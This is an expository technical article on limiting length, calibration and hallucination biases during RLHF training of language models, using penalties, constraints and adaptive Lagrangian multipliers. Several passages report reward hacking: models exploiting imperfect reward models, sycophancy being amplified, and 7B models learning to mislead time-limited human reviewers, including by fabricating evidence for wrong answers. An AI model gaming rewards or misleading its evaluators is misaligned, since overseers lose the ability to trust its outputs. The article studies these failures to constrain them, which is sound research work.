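# Bounding a Language Model's Measurable Biases During Training

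## What is being bounded, and why during training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further to raise a score that stands for the quality of its answers. The score is always imperfect, so this training shifts the model in systematic ways. Its answers get longer, its stated confidence matches its accuracy less closely, and it makes false statements more often. Bounding a bias means measuring one of these shifts, setting a maximum for it, and training the model so that the finished version does not exceed that maximum.

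In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, for 600 steps against a network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Average answer length rose from 192 to 204 tokens. Accuracy stayed at 0.56 on TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions with free-form answers, and went from 0.60 to 0.61 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, a change within the noise. The growth in length is modest, but training cut every answer off at 256 tokens, which left little room for more.

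In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found much stronger growth in answer length in models built on Llama-7B (7 billion parameters). On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens. They then grouped the answers by length into 20-token bins and compared scores within each bin before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores within bins, and the rest came from longer answers. The within-bin share was 27% on general dialogue and 53% on technical questions, where answers were close to the length limit before training.

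*Bias* here means a systematic departure of a model's outputs from a stated target on one measurable feature. In these cases the feature is length, and the target might be the starting model's average or the length the developer thinks the content needs. This differs from statistical bias, which is the gap between an estimator's average value and the quantity it estimates, and from inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions that lead a learning method to one generalisation rather than another from the same data. Social bias, the unequal treatment or portrayal of groups of people, counts as bias in the sense used here if someone states a target and measures the distance from it.

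When people dislike a long answer, the reason is usually padding. Nobody can measure padding, so developers count tokens. The token count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that can't be measured. The reward score is also a proxy, for what people would judge good if they had enough time and knowledge. A bias bound therefore uses one proxy to limit how far training optimizes another, and both can be wrong.

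### Training after pretraining

Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or larger models, and train the network to reproduce those responses token by token.

To go further they need a score for responses that nobody has written yet. They show annotators two responses to the same prompt, record which one the annotator prefers, and train a second network, the *reward model*, to score the preferred one higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

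$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the preferred response, $y^{-}$ the other response, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

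Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the model, now called the *policy*, which gives a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The loop also penalizes the policy for moving too far from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model. When the scores are learned from human choices, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

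The update needs some idea of what counts as a high score for a given prompt. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard method, trains another network to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lamparth and colleagues used, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, write the resulting *advantage* of response $i$ as

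$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose four answers score 2, 2, 4 and 4. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the two better-scoring answers also happen to be the longer ones, the update raises the probability of everything in them, padding included.

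Whatever the method, the goal is nearly always the same KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy is $\pi$ and the reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $\mathcal D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The notation under the first $\mathbb{E}$ means that prompts come from $\mathcal D$ and responses from the policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *KL divergence*: the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The number $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted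 per unit of divergence. Its effect depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

### How an imperfect reward amplifies its own faults

If training could pick any distribution at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A response's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The factor depends only on the score, so a response that scores well because it is right gets the same boost as one that scores equally well because it is long.

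Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with 100 tokens half the time and 200 tokens the other half, for an average of 150, and the long answer scores half a point more. With $\beta=1$, the solution puts 62% of the probability on the long answer, which raises the average to 162 tokens. With $\beta=0.1$, it puts 99% there, for an average of 199, so a small difference in score can make nearly every answer long.

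Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general version. Their concern was sycophancy, agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any bounded feature $g$ of a response. When the pull of the reward is weak, the shift in the average of $g$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g,\,r)$$

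so a feature drifts upward whenever it goes together with reward among the reference model's own answers to a prompt. Why it does so makes no difference. The theorem also says when to expect little drift: if the reference model almost never varies on the feature, the covariance is near zero and there is nothing to amplify. At stronger pressure the approximation can mislead even about direction, because a few rare answers with extreme scores may come to dominate. And the result describes the ideal solution, which real training only approaches.

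*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously take a longer answer for a better or more complete one, which is a plausible source of the covariance with length. Singhal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72 between length and score within batches on WebGPT, for a reward model that picked the human-preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. When they balanced its training data by length, the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. A different intervention halved the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy, but the policy can still exploit the correlation that remains.

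With enough optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while quality stalls and then declines. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between proxy reward and true reward grew predictably with optimisation strength. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) with a deliberately crude reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7 while a separate score for correct answers stayed near zero, and responses grew from 107 words to 193. A hand-built reward is easier to exploit than learned preference scores, so the experiment shows the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

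Human approval offers limited protection because it can rise without a matching gain in correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on reading comprehension and programming, then asked people working under time limits to judge the outputs. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On reading comprehension, the models learned, among other things, to fabricate evidence for wrong answers.

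The KL term restrains all this, but it also restrains every other change to the model. Singhal and colleagues tripled its weight, from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT, this shortened answers from 230 tokens to 120 but also removed a little under half of the reward gain. On the other two datasets, length hardly changed (257 to 250 tokens, and 94 to 97), but reward still dropped. A developer who wants to control length therefore has to include it in the objective.

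### Penalty and constraint

There are two ways to put it there. Let $b(x,y)$ measure the bias of a response, for instance its token count. A *penalty* subtracts a fixed amount of reward per unit of bias:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\, b(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

A *constraint* leaves the reward alone and limits where the solution may lie:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[b(x,y)\big]\le c$$

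With a penalty the developer chooses the price $\lambda$ and accepts whatever level results. With a constraint the developer chooses the level $c$, the *bias bound*, and leaves the price to the training. (Calibration error belongs to a set of answers rather than to any single one, so its constraint takes a different form.)

In the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and got average lengths of 204, 188 and 170 tokens. A developer who needed an average of 180 would have to guess a penalty between 4 and 8, train, measure the result, and perhaps train again. They would have to repeat this search for a new reward model with a different scale.

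For some problems, no penalty weight gives the same solution as a constraint. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges deep learning researchers to adopt constraints, gives the simple example of minimizing $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a small limit. The solution is the point where $\sin x$ equals the limit. If a weighted penalty on $\sin x$ replaces the limit, any weight below 1 leads to $x=\pi/2$, where the violation is largest. Any weight above 1 leads to $x=0$, which more than satisfies the limit but gives the worst value of the objective.

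This may not apply to language models as clearly as the example suggests. If training could choose any distribution, expected reward and expected bias would be linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL term would be convex, so some penalty coefficient would produce any bias level strictly inside the achievable range. Actual training adjusts network weights, where that argument no longer holds, and even when a suitable coefficient exists, someone has to find it.

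Constrained methods automate the search with a *multiplier*, a weight on the constraint that rises when the policy violates the bound and falls when it meets it. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a budget for the average number of tokens. Once the policy stays within that budget, the multiplier drops to zero and ordinary training resumes, whereas a fixed penalty still applies to every token even after answers are short enough.

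A constraint of this kind still allows individual responses to exceed the limit. *Leash* (2025) starts with a limit on the length of every response and relaxes it to a limit on the average length, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee anything about all possible responses. So a policy that averages 300 tokens can still produce an answer of 3,000.

The KL term can also be either a penalty or a bound. In the objective above it is a penalty, so one chooses the weight $\beta$ and training determines the distance from the reference model. Chittepu and colleagues describe an earlier method, Safe RLHF, that caps the divergence at a chosen value and places a second cap on expected harmfulness. Shapira and colleagues required that training not increase sycophancy and looked for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF solution that meets this requirement. They found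 that this amounts to a penalty on agreement whose size follows from the requirement. Choosing a penalty by hand is still sensible when one knows what the weight should be, as when each token costs a known sum to generate.

### The three proxies, and why not correct the outputs afterwards

Three quantities account for most attempts at bounding so far:

- **Output length**, in tokens, stands in for needless verbosity.
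- **Calibration error**, the gap between the confidence a model states and the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence, stands in for misplaced certainty.
- **Hallucination rate**, the share of answers (or of claims within answers) that a model asserts although they are false or unsupported, stands in for untrustworthiness on matters of fact.

Plain reward training does not increase every one of these biases in every run. In the Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct runs, calibration error was 0.26 before training and 0.25 after, and it reached 0.41 only under the heaviest length penalty. That rise is an example of *bias substitution*, in which suppressing one bias pushes the policy into another. The reward model may also encourage hallucination. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit of the reward model they used, which found that it scored answers higher for hallucinated supporting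 details that a separate judge model marked down.

Instead of changing training, a developer could fix the outputs afterward by cutting long answers, rescaling stated confidence, or discarding doubtful claims. This is cheaper and easy to undo, but it can only work with what the policy already produces. Sahoo and Shenk's model had to end each response with a line giving its answer, and responses were limited to 256 tokens throughout. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so responses grew until most were cut off before the answer line. The share with a readable answer line fell from 90% to 11%. Including a length penalty in the training objective gives the policy an incentive to fit its answer within the limit.

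Choosing among several outputs has a related weakness. A common filter, *best-of-N*, samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues proved that this amplifies features through the same kind of covariance as training. In the example with equally likely answers of 100 and 200 tokens, best-of-4 returns the long one 15 times out of 16. Filtering on a direct measure of the bias avoids the problem but requires extra samples for every query.

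A fixed rule for rescaling confidence, such as turning every stated 90% into 70%, can correct uniform overconfidence, but it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. It therefore can't reverse the drop seen in the Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct runs, where the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65 under the heaviest length penalty.

Training weakens human review most directly, because the same training that causes the drift also makes it harder for reviewers to see. In a study by Wen and colleagues, reviewers accepted a model's wrong answers more often after RLHF, by 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 on programming.

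## Choosing the form and level of a bias bound

Suppose a developer wants an assistant whose answers average at most 400 tokens, whose calibration error is at most 0.05, and which asserts something false or unsupported in at most 10% of its responses. Before training starts, the developer has to decide what each limit applies to and what to base its value on, and work out whether any model can meet all three at once.

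Most such limits fit one general form, the constraint introduced above, written here with $\phi(x,y)$ for the measured feature and $b$ for the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\phi(x,y)\big]\le b$$

For length, $\phi$ is the token count and $b$ is 400. For hallucination, $\phi$ is 1 if the response asserts something false or unsupported and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of such responses, and $b$ is 0.10. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) uses features of this kind to express requirements such as "every text is about sports" and "half of the texts mention a female character". The second requirement applies to the whole collection of outputs, since any single text either mentions a female character or doesn't. Many social biases are also properties of the whole collection.

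Calibration error adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy over several ranges of stated confidence, and each gap is the absolute value of an average. A developer can bound each gap separately or bound a related plain average, such as the Brier score (the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not).

### What an average hides

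If 90% of the assistant's responses have 200 tokens and 10% have 2,200, the mean is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 2,200 = 400, and the length bound holds. That is fine if the developer only cares about the total cost of generation. It is less fine for the users who get the long responses. Suppose that those responses all go to simple factual questions, which make up a tenth of the prompts, and that the reference model averages 390 tokens. Five forms of bound then give different verdicts on the same model:

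| Bound on | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The average | Mean length at most 400 | Passes (400) |
| Every response | No response over 400 tokens | Fails (10% are over) |
| The share above a level | At most 5% of responses over 1,000 tokens | Fails (10%) |
| Each group of prompts | Mean length at most 400 in every group | Fails (2,200 on factual questions) |
| The change from the reference model | Mean length at most 20 tokens above the reference | Passes (10 above) |

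An average restricts extremes a little. Lengths can't be negative, so with a mean of 400 tokens, fewer than 20% of responses can exceed 2,000. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that any share below that limit is possible, because that share of cases can have a value just over the threshold while the rest are zero.

When the feature can be negative, even this weak restriction disappears. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a network that scores the harmfulness of a response and counted any score above 0 as unsafe. One response at −10 and another at +5 average −2.5, so a very safe response can offset an unsafe one. They tested two models trained with Safe RLHF, which bounds the average score. Llama3.2-3B averaged −6.92 and Alpaca-7B −12.50, both far below the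 limit of 0, but 23% of Llama's responses and 9% of Alpaca's scored as unsafe.

### Alternatives to the average

Training can't guarantee the obvious remedy, a bound on every response, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of tokens. It can only make violations rare. *Safe RLHF* (2023) began with a bound on every response and then, like *Leash*, settled for a bound on the average. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many others have done the same. A hard cap at generation time does guarantee a maximum length, but it may cut answers off in the middle.

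Peng and colleagues came closer by penalising only the excess over the limit, using the average of $\max(\phi(x,y)-b,\,0)$. This term is zero for any response within the limit, so safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. The share of responses within the limit rose to 91% for Llama3.2-3B and 96% for Alpaca-7B. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated only 69% and 72% of responses safe. That was still much better than the Safe RLHF models (46% and 51%), but the gap shows how much of the apparent safety depended on the scoring network.

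A bound on the share of responses above a level $\ell$ tolerates a few violations and says how many:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\phi(x,y)>\ell\big)\le\varepsilon$$

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is an average bound on a different feature, which is 1 when the response exceeds the level and 0 otherwise. It therefore fits the general form, but the new feature has the same value for a response of 1,001 tokens as for one of 9,000. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter alternative, a bound on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst $\varepsilon$ of cases. If the longest 5% of responses average no more than 1,000 tokens, then at most 5% of responses can exceed 1,000. An extremely long response also raises this average more than a slightly long one does.

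Separate bounds for groups of prompts prevent low bias on one kind of question from offsetting high bias on another. *LACONIC* limits the average response length across all prompts, so that olympiad problems can take more tokens than simple arithmetic. Group bounds would allow this too, and would also prevent padding on the arithmetic. However, someone must choose a level for every group, and the measurements are noisier because each group has fewer prompts. *The Perfect Blend*, a paper on training for several tasks together, similarly argues that a single stopping point for all tasks is impractical because each reward model may have its own flaws.

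Even a single average depends on the mixture of prompts used to compute it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC training produced a 1.5-billion-parameter model that averaged 2,462 tokens over four mathematics benchmarks, with averages ranging from 1,556 on MATH to 3,976 on the harder AIME 2024. Part of the excess over the budget may come from the maximum length, which was about 4,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in evaluation. Either way, a developer who expects different prompts after release should check whether the bound holds on those prompts.

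A bound on the change from the reference model is an ordinary average bound if it limits only the change in the mean, with $b$ equal to the reference model's level plus the permitted increase. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt gives a different bound. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on data that included harmful examples, and checked for damage on 5,000 safe responses. They counted a response as degraded if its log-probability fell by more than 0.1, which makes it about 10% less likely, and allowed at most 5% of responses to degrade. This comparison distinguishes damage caused by fine-tuning from the effect of prompts that were already difficult. It also allows any faults the reference model already has, so an assistant that hallucinated in 30% of its responses before fine-tuning could continue to do so.

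A count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so it gives gradient-based training no direction to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore used a ramp, which at their settings is 0 for no fall, 0.5 for a fall of 0.05, 1 for a fall of 0.1, and so on upward. The ramp is never below the count, so keeping its average at or below 5% guarantees that the share of degraded responses is also at or below 5% on the same data. But limiting the ramp is much stricter than limiting the share. If every response fell by 0.01, none would count as degraded, yet the ramp would average 10%, twice the limit. Anyone who uses such a substitute should also report the actual share, since the model may have lost performance to meet a much tighter bound than the stated one.

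### One side or two

A one-sided bound suits a feature that is harmful in one direction only. For length, that is often untrue, because very short answers leave things out. A two-sided band sets a floor as well, and Dhillon and colleagues write it as two one-sided bounds:

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi]\le u\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[-\phi]\le -l$$

With $l=300$ and $u=400$, the assistant's mean length must lie between 300 and 400 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues require the average to equal a target, which is the limiting case $l=u$.

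Calibration error needs no lower bound, because it counts both overconfidence and underconfidence. The signed difference between average confidence and accuracy would need both an upper and a lower bound, because a large negative value is also an error. Hallucination is only harmful when it is too high, but a model can reduce it to zero by declining every question, so its upper bound needs to be paired with a lower bound on the share of questions the model answers.

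### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to set a bound is to derive it from a budget. *LACONIC* bases its token limit on deployment targets such as latency and computing resources. If a service generates 50 tokens per second and responses should take 8 seconds on average, the limit on average length is 400 tokens. If the operator instead promises users that 95% of responses will finish within 8 seconds, the bound should limit the share of responses longer than 400 tokens to 5%.

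The reference model's own level is another natural choice for the bound when the aim is to prevent drift. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, this bound would have ruled out any growth in average length. Setting it requires measuring only one model before training, but it's a poor choice if the starting level is already too high or if some growth would be useful.

A third approach is to find the point where more of a measured quantity no longer means better answers. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used that point as a constraint in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), building on Gao and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), mentioned earlier. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model family of at most 1.5 billion parameters, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply matched a human's in words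 and phrasing (METEOR), and the other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question.

They first trained models to maximise one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score, which rose and then fell. They called the reward value at which the score peaked the *proxy point*. Where the score peaked for one reward depended on the other, so they also fitted a surface to the score as a function of both rewards and found the pair of values that maximised it. Their constrained runs used 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

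The most successful versions kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring both rewards to reach their proxy points. Over five random seeds, they scored higher than ordinary PPO with fixed reward weights, even though PPO had as many preliminary runs to choose its weights. By the end, holding the rewards exactly at the proxy points worked slightly better than letting them go higher. Moving the thresholds 10% up or down lowered the final score. A version that maximised the rewards with the proxy points as ceilings did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable multipliers. That version is the closest of those tested to a bias bound, so the experiment is better evidence for choosing thresholds this way than for enforcing them as upper limits.

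The evaluation score was also a stand-in for human ratings. It averaged six automatic metrics, three for overlap with the human reply and three for diversity. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics to make overoptimisation visible, not to model human preferences. Finding the peak with real ratings would cost far more. To save computation, they also tried a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single, longer run. It scored well, though in one run it settled on a local maximum.

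*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a reward model built on a language model. It located the proxy point several times and kept the most conservative value, which is a sensible precaution if the point moves between runs. But there may be no turning point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small, exactly solvable example with two faulty proxies. One overrates rare, poor outputs, and optimising it raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. Optimising the other, which overrates an output that is already common, lowers the true reward from the start. The example doesn't simulate neural-network training, but it shows why a developer shouldn't assume that some amount of drift is beneficial.

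This approach makes sense for the assistant's response length. The developer can train a few versions with different average lengths, have people rate them, and set the bound where ratings stop improving. The approach makes less sense for hallucination, because fewer false statements are better all the way to zero. That bound depends on how much harm is acceptable and how much helpfulness the developer would give up to avoid it. *MultiRisk* (2025), which controls two harmfulness scores and an uncertainty measure by setting thresholds at test time, varies the limits and plots the resulting helpfulness. The same kind of plot for a few training runs would show the developer how much helpfulness is lost each time the bound is tightened.

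### Whether any model can meet all the bounds

A set of bounds is *feasible* if at least one policy satisfies all of them. Khalifa and colleagues assume feasibility in their proof that a unique best distribution exists. In practice, the network must also be able to represent such a policy, and training must be able to reach it.

An unhelpful model can meet all three of the assistant's bounds. If it declines every question in ten tokens, it meets the limits on length and hallucination, and if it never states a confidence, there is no calibration error to measure. The reward should discourage this, but a developer who wants a guarantee may also require the model to answer at least 85% of questions. Suppose the model knows the right answer to 70% of them and any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Then at least 15% of its responses will be wrong, and no policy with the same knowledge can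 meet the 10% limit on hallucination.

A floor of 80% is just feasible, but only if the model declines two-thirds of the questions it would get wrong and none that it would get right. If it declined at random, it would have to decline two-thirds of all questions to meet the hallucination bound. How strict the hallucination bound and the answering floor can be together therefore depends on how well the model can identify the questions it would get wrong.

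It also helps if some policy meets every bound with a margin. The usual theory of multipliers relies on this property, called *Slater's condition*. Peng and colleagues note that a bound on every response may not satisfy it. In their version, the average excess must be zero and can't be negative, so no policy has a margin. A margin also helps in practice because the developer measures a bias only on a sample.

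If a bound is infeasible, the multiplier keeps climbing during training while the measured bias levels off above the bound and the reward declines. A capped multiplier climbs to its cap and stays there. When two bounds conflict, progress on one tends to undo progress on the other. A cap that is too low or a run that is too short can produce the same pattern, so it's worth raising the cap or extending the run before giving up on the bound. An oscillating multiplier is a different problem. Moskovitz and colleagues show a run in which the multipliers and both rewards swung widely even though the thresholds were within reach, and they warn that averaging over runs can hide these swings.

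Their threshold search also wasted most of a run on targets that the policy couldn't reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. To avoid this, they started from thresholds near the original model's scores and limited each attempt to an eighth of the training steps. A developer choosing bounds by hand can similarly measure the reference model, train briefly with each bound alone, then combine the bounds at loose levels and tighten one at a time. A bound that fails alone will also fail in combination, but bounds that each pass alone may still conflict when combined.

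## Enforcing a bound with penalties and adaptive multipliers

A developer who has chosen a bound of 400 tokens still needs a training procedure that enforces it. Reinforcement learning only maximises a score, so the usual approach includes the bound in the score and adjusts its weight during training.

Write $J(\pi)$ for the ordinary objective, expected reward minus the KL term, and $\bar\phi(\pi)$ for the policy's average on the measured feature. The developer wants the largest $J(\pi)$ for which $\bar\phi(\pi)\le b$. The *Lagrangian* puts both parts in one expression:

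$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-b\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

This helps because training can be seen as a game against an opponent who looks at the policy and then picks the multiplier $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the bound, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower $L$ without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy meets the bound, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which makes $L$ equal to $J(\pi)$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the bound.

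Training reverses the order. For each $\lambda$ there is a policy that maximises $L$, and the value it reaches is the *dual function* $D(\lambda)$. This value is never lower than the best $J$ within the bound, because the bracket is zero or negative for any policy that meets the bound. So one looks for the $\lambda$ at which $D$ is lowest. The slope of $D$ at a given $\lambda$ is $b$ minus the average bias of the policy that is best there. Going downhill thus means raising $\lambda$ when the average is above the bound and lowering it when the average is below, which gives two alternating steps:

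1. Keep $\lambda$ fixed and train the policy on the reward $r(x,y)-\lambda\,\phi(x,y)$. The remaining term, $\lambda b$, is the same for every response and drops out.
2. Measure the average bias $\hat\phi$ on the current batch and set $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat\phi-b)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Taking the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward the policy for being biased. A fixed penalty uses the same procedure without the multiplier update.

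It is convenient to measure the violation relative to the bound, as $\hat\phi/b-1$, so that one step size suits features on different scales. With a bound of 400 tokens, a step size of 0.5 and a multiplier that starts at zero, four batches give these updates:

| Batch mean (tokens) | Relative violation | Change in $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| 460 | 0.15 | +0.075 | 0.225 |
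| 410 | 0.025 | +0.0125 | 0.2375 |
| 380 | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0.2125 |

The multiplier is now the reward lost per 400 tokens, so a value of 0.2125 comes to about 0.0005 per token. The multiplier doesn't return to zero as soon as the average length falls below 400 tokens, which is reasonable because responses would probably grow longer again without a penalty.

In principle, the policy step should run until the policy is the best one for the current $\lambda$, but that would take far too much computation. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies constraints to supervised fine-tuning, takes a small number of policy steps for each multiplier step. It also gives every training example its own multiplier, because it bounds each example separately, whereas a bound on an average needs only one multiplier.

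### The multiplier as a price

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a short one of 200 tokens with reward 0.5 and a long one of 600 tokens with reward 1.0. The reference model gives each half the time, and $\beta=0.5$. Without a bound, the exact solution given earlier weights the answers by $e^{0.5/0.5} \approx 2.72$ and $e^{1.0/0.5} \approx 7.39$, so the trained policy picks the long answer 73% of the time and averages 492 tokens.

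A bound of 400 tokens requires an even split. The two answers must therefore be worth the same after the length charge:

$$0.5-200\lambda=1.0-600\lambda\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{0.5}{400}=0.00125\ \text{per token}$$

Expected reward falls from 0.87 to 0.75. Other bounds need other multipliers:

| Bound (tokens) | Share of long answers | $\lambda$ per token | Expected reward | Objective $J$ |
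|---|---|---|---|---|
| 492 or more | 73% | 0 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 450 | 62.5% | 0.0006 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 50% | 0.00125 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 25% | 0.0026 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Tightening the bound from 400 to 399 reduces the share of long answers to 49.75% and lowers the objective by about 0.00125, which is the multiplier. In general, lowering the bound $b$ by one token lowers the optimal value by about $\lambda$, because $b$ appears in the Lagrangian only in the term $+\lambda b$. The policy also shifts slightly, but it was already optimal, so the shift barely changes the Lagrangian's value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* accordingly calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation.

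The multiplier measures the change in the objective, which can differ from the change in reward. In this example, each token removed lowers expected reward by 0.00125 at every bound. At 450 tokens, the objective falls by only half as much, because a shorter average also brings the policy closer to the reference model and reduces the KL penalty. At 300 tokens, it falls by twice as much, because the average is already shorter than the reference model's and reducing it further increases the KL penalty. The multiplier is also accurate only for small changes in the bound, as the table shows.

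The effect of a fixed penalty depends on the scale of the reward. In the example, if a new reward model doubles both scores, a penalty of 0.00125 per token leaves the long answer half a point ahead, and the policy returns to 73% long answers and an average of 492 tokens. An adaptive multiplier would rise to 0.0025 and restore the average of 400.

### Safe RLHF

Constrained reinforcement learning long predates its use on language models, which began in 2023. *Safe RLHF* describes itself as the first work to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF, although Moskovitz and colleagues released their constrained method in the same month. *Safe RLHF* trains a policy to maximise helpfulness subject to a bound on harmfulness, alternating between updates to the policy and the multiplier as described above.

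The bound needed a harmfulness score with a meaningful zero. A network trained only on comparisons doesn't provide one, because its training depends only on the differences between scores. Dai and colleagues, who developed the method, therefore had annotators say which of two responses was more harmful and also label each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories. They added a term to the training loss of the *cost model*, the network that scores harmfulness, to push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Any learned score used in a bound, such as a hallucination detector's, needs a similar anchor, but a token count already has a meaningful zero.

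They ran the procedure three times on Alpaca-7B, adding new adversarial prompts in the later rounds. They report that human evaluators found the model both more helpful and less harmful afterwards, and that the method balanced the two better than fixed weights did. But Chittepu and colleagues point out that nothing in the method guarantees that the finished model meets its constraint.

The same Lagrangian can also work without training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

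### Where the multiplier enters GRPO

GRPO complicates the policy step because it standardises scores within each group of responses to the same prompt. A developer can combine reward and bias into $S_i=r_i-\lambda\phi_i$ and then standardise,

$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

or standardise each signal separately and then combine them:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\lambda\,\frac{\phi_i-\bar\phi}{\sigma_\phi}$$

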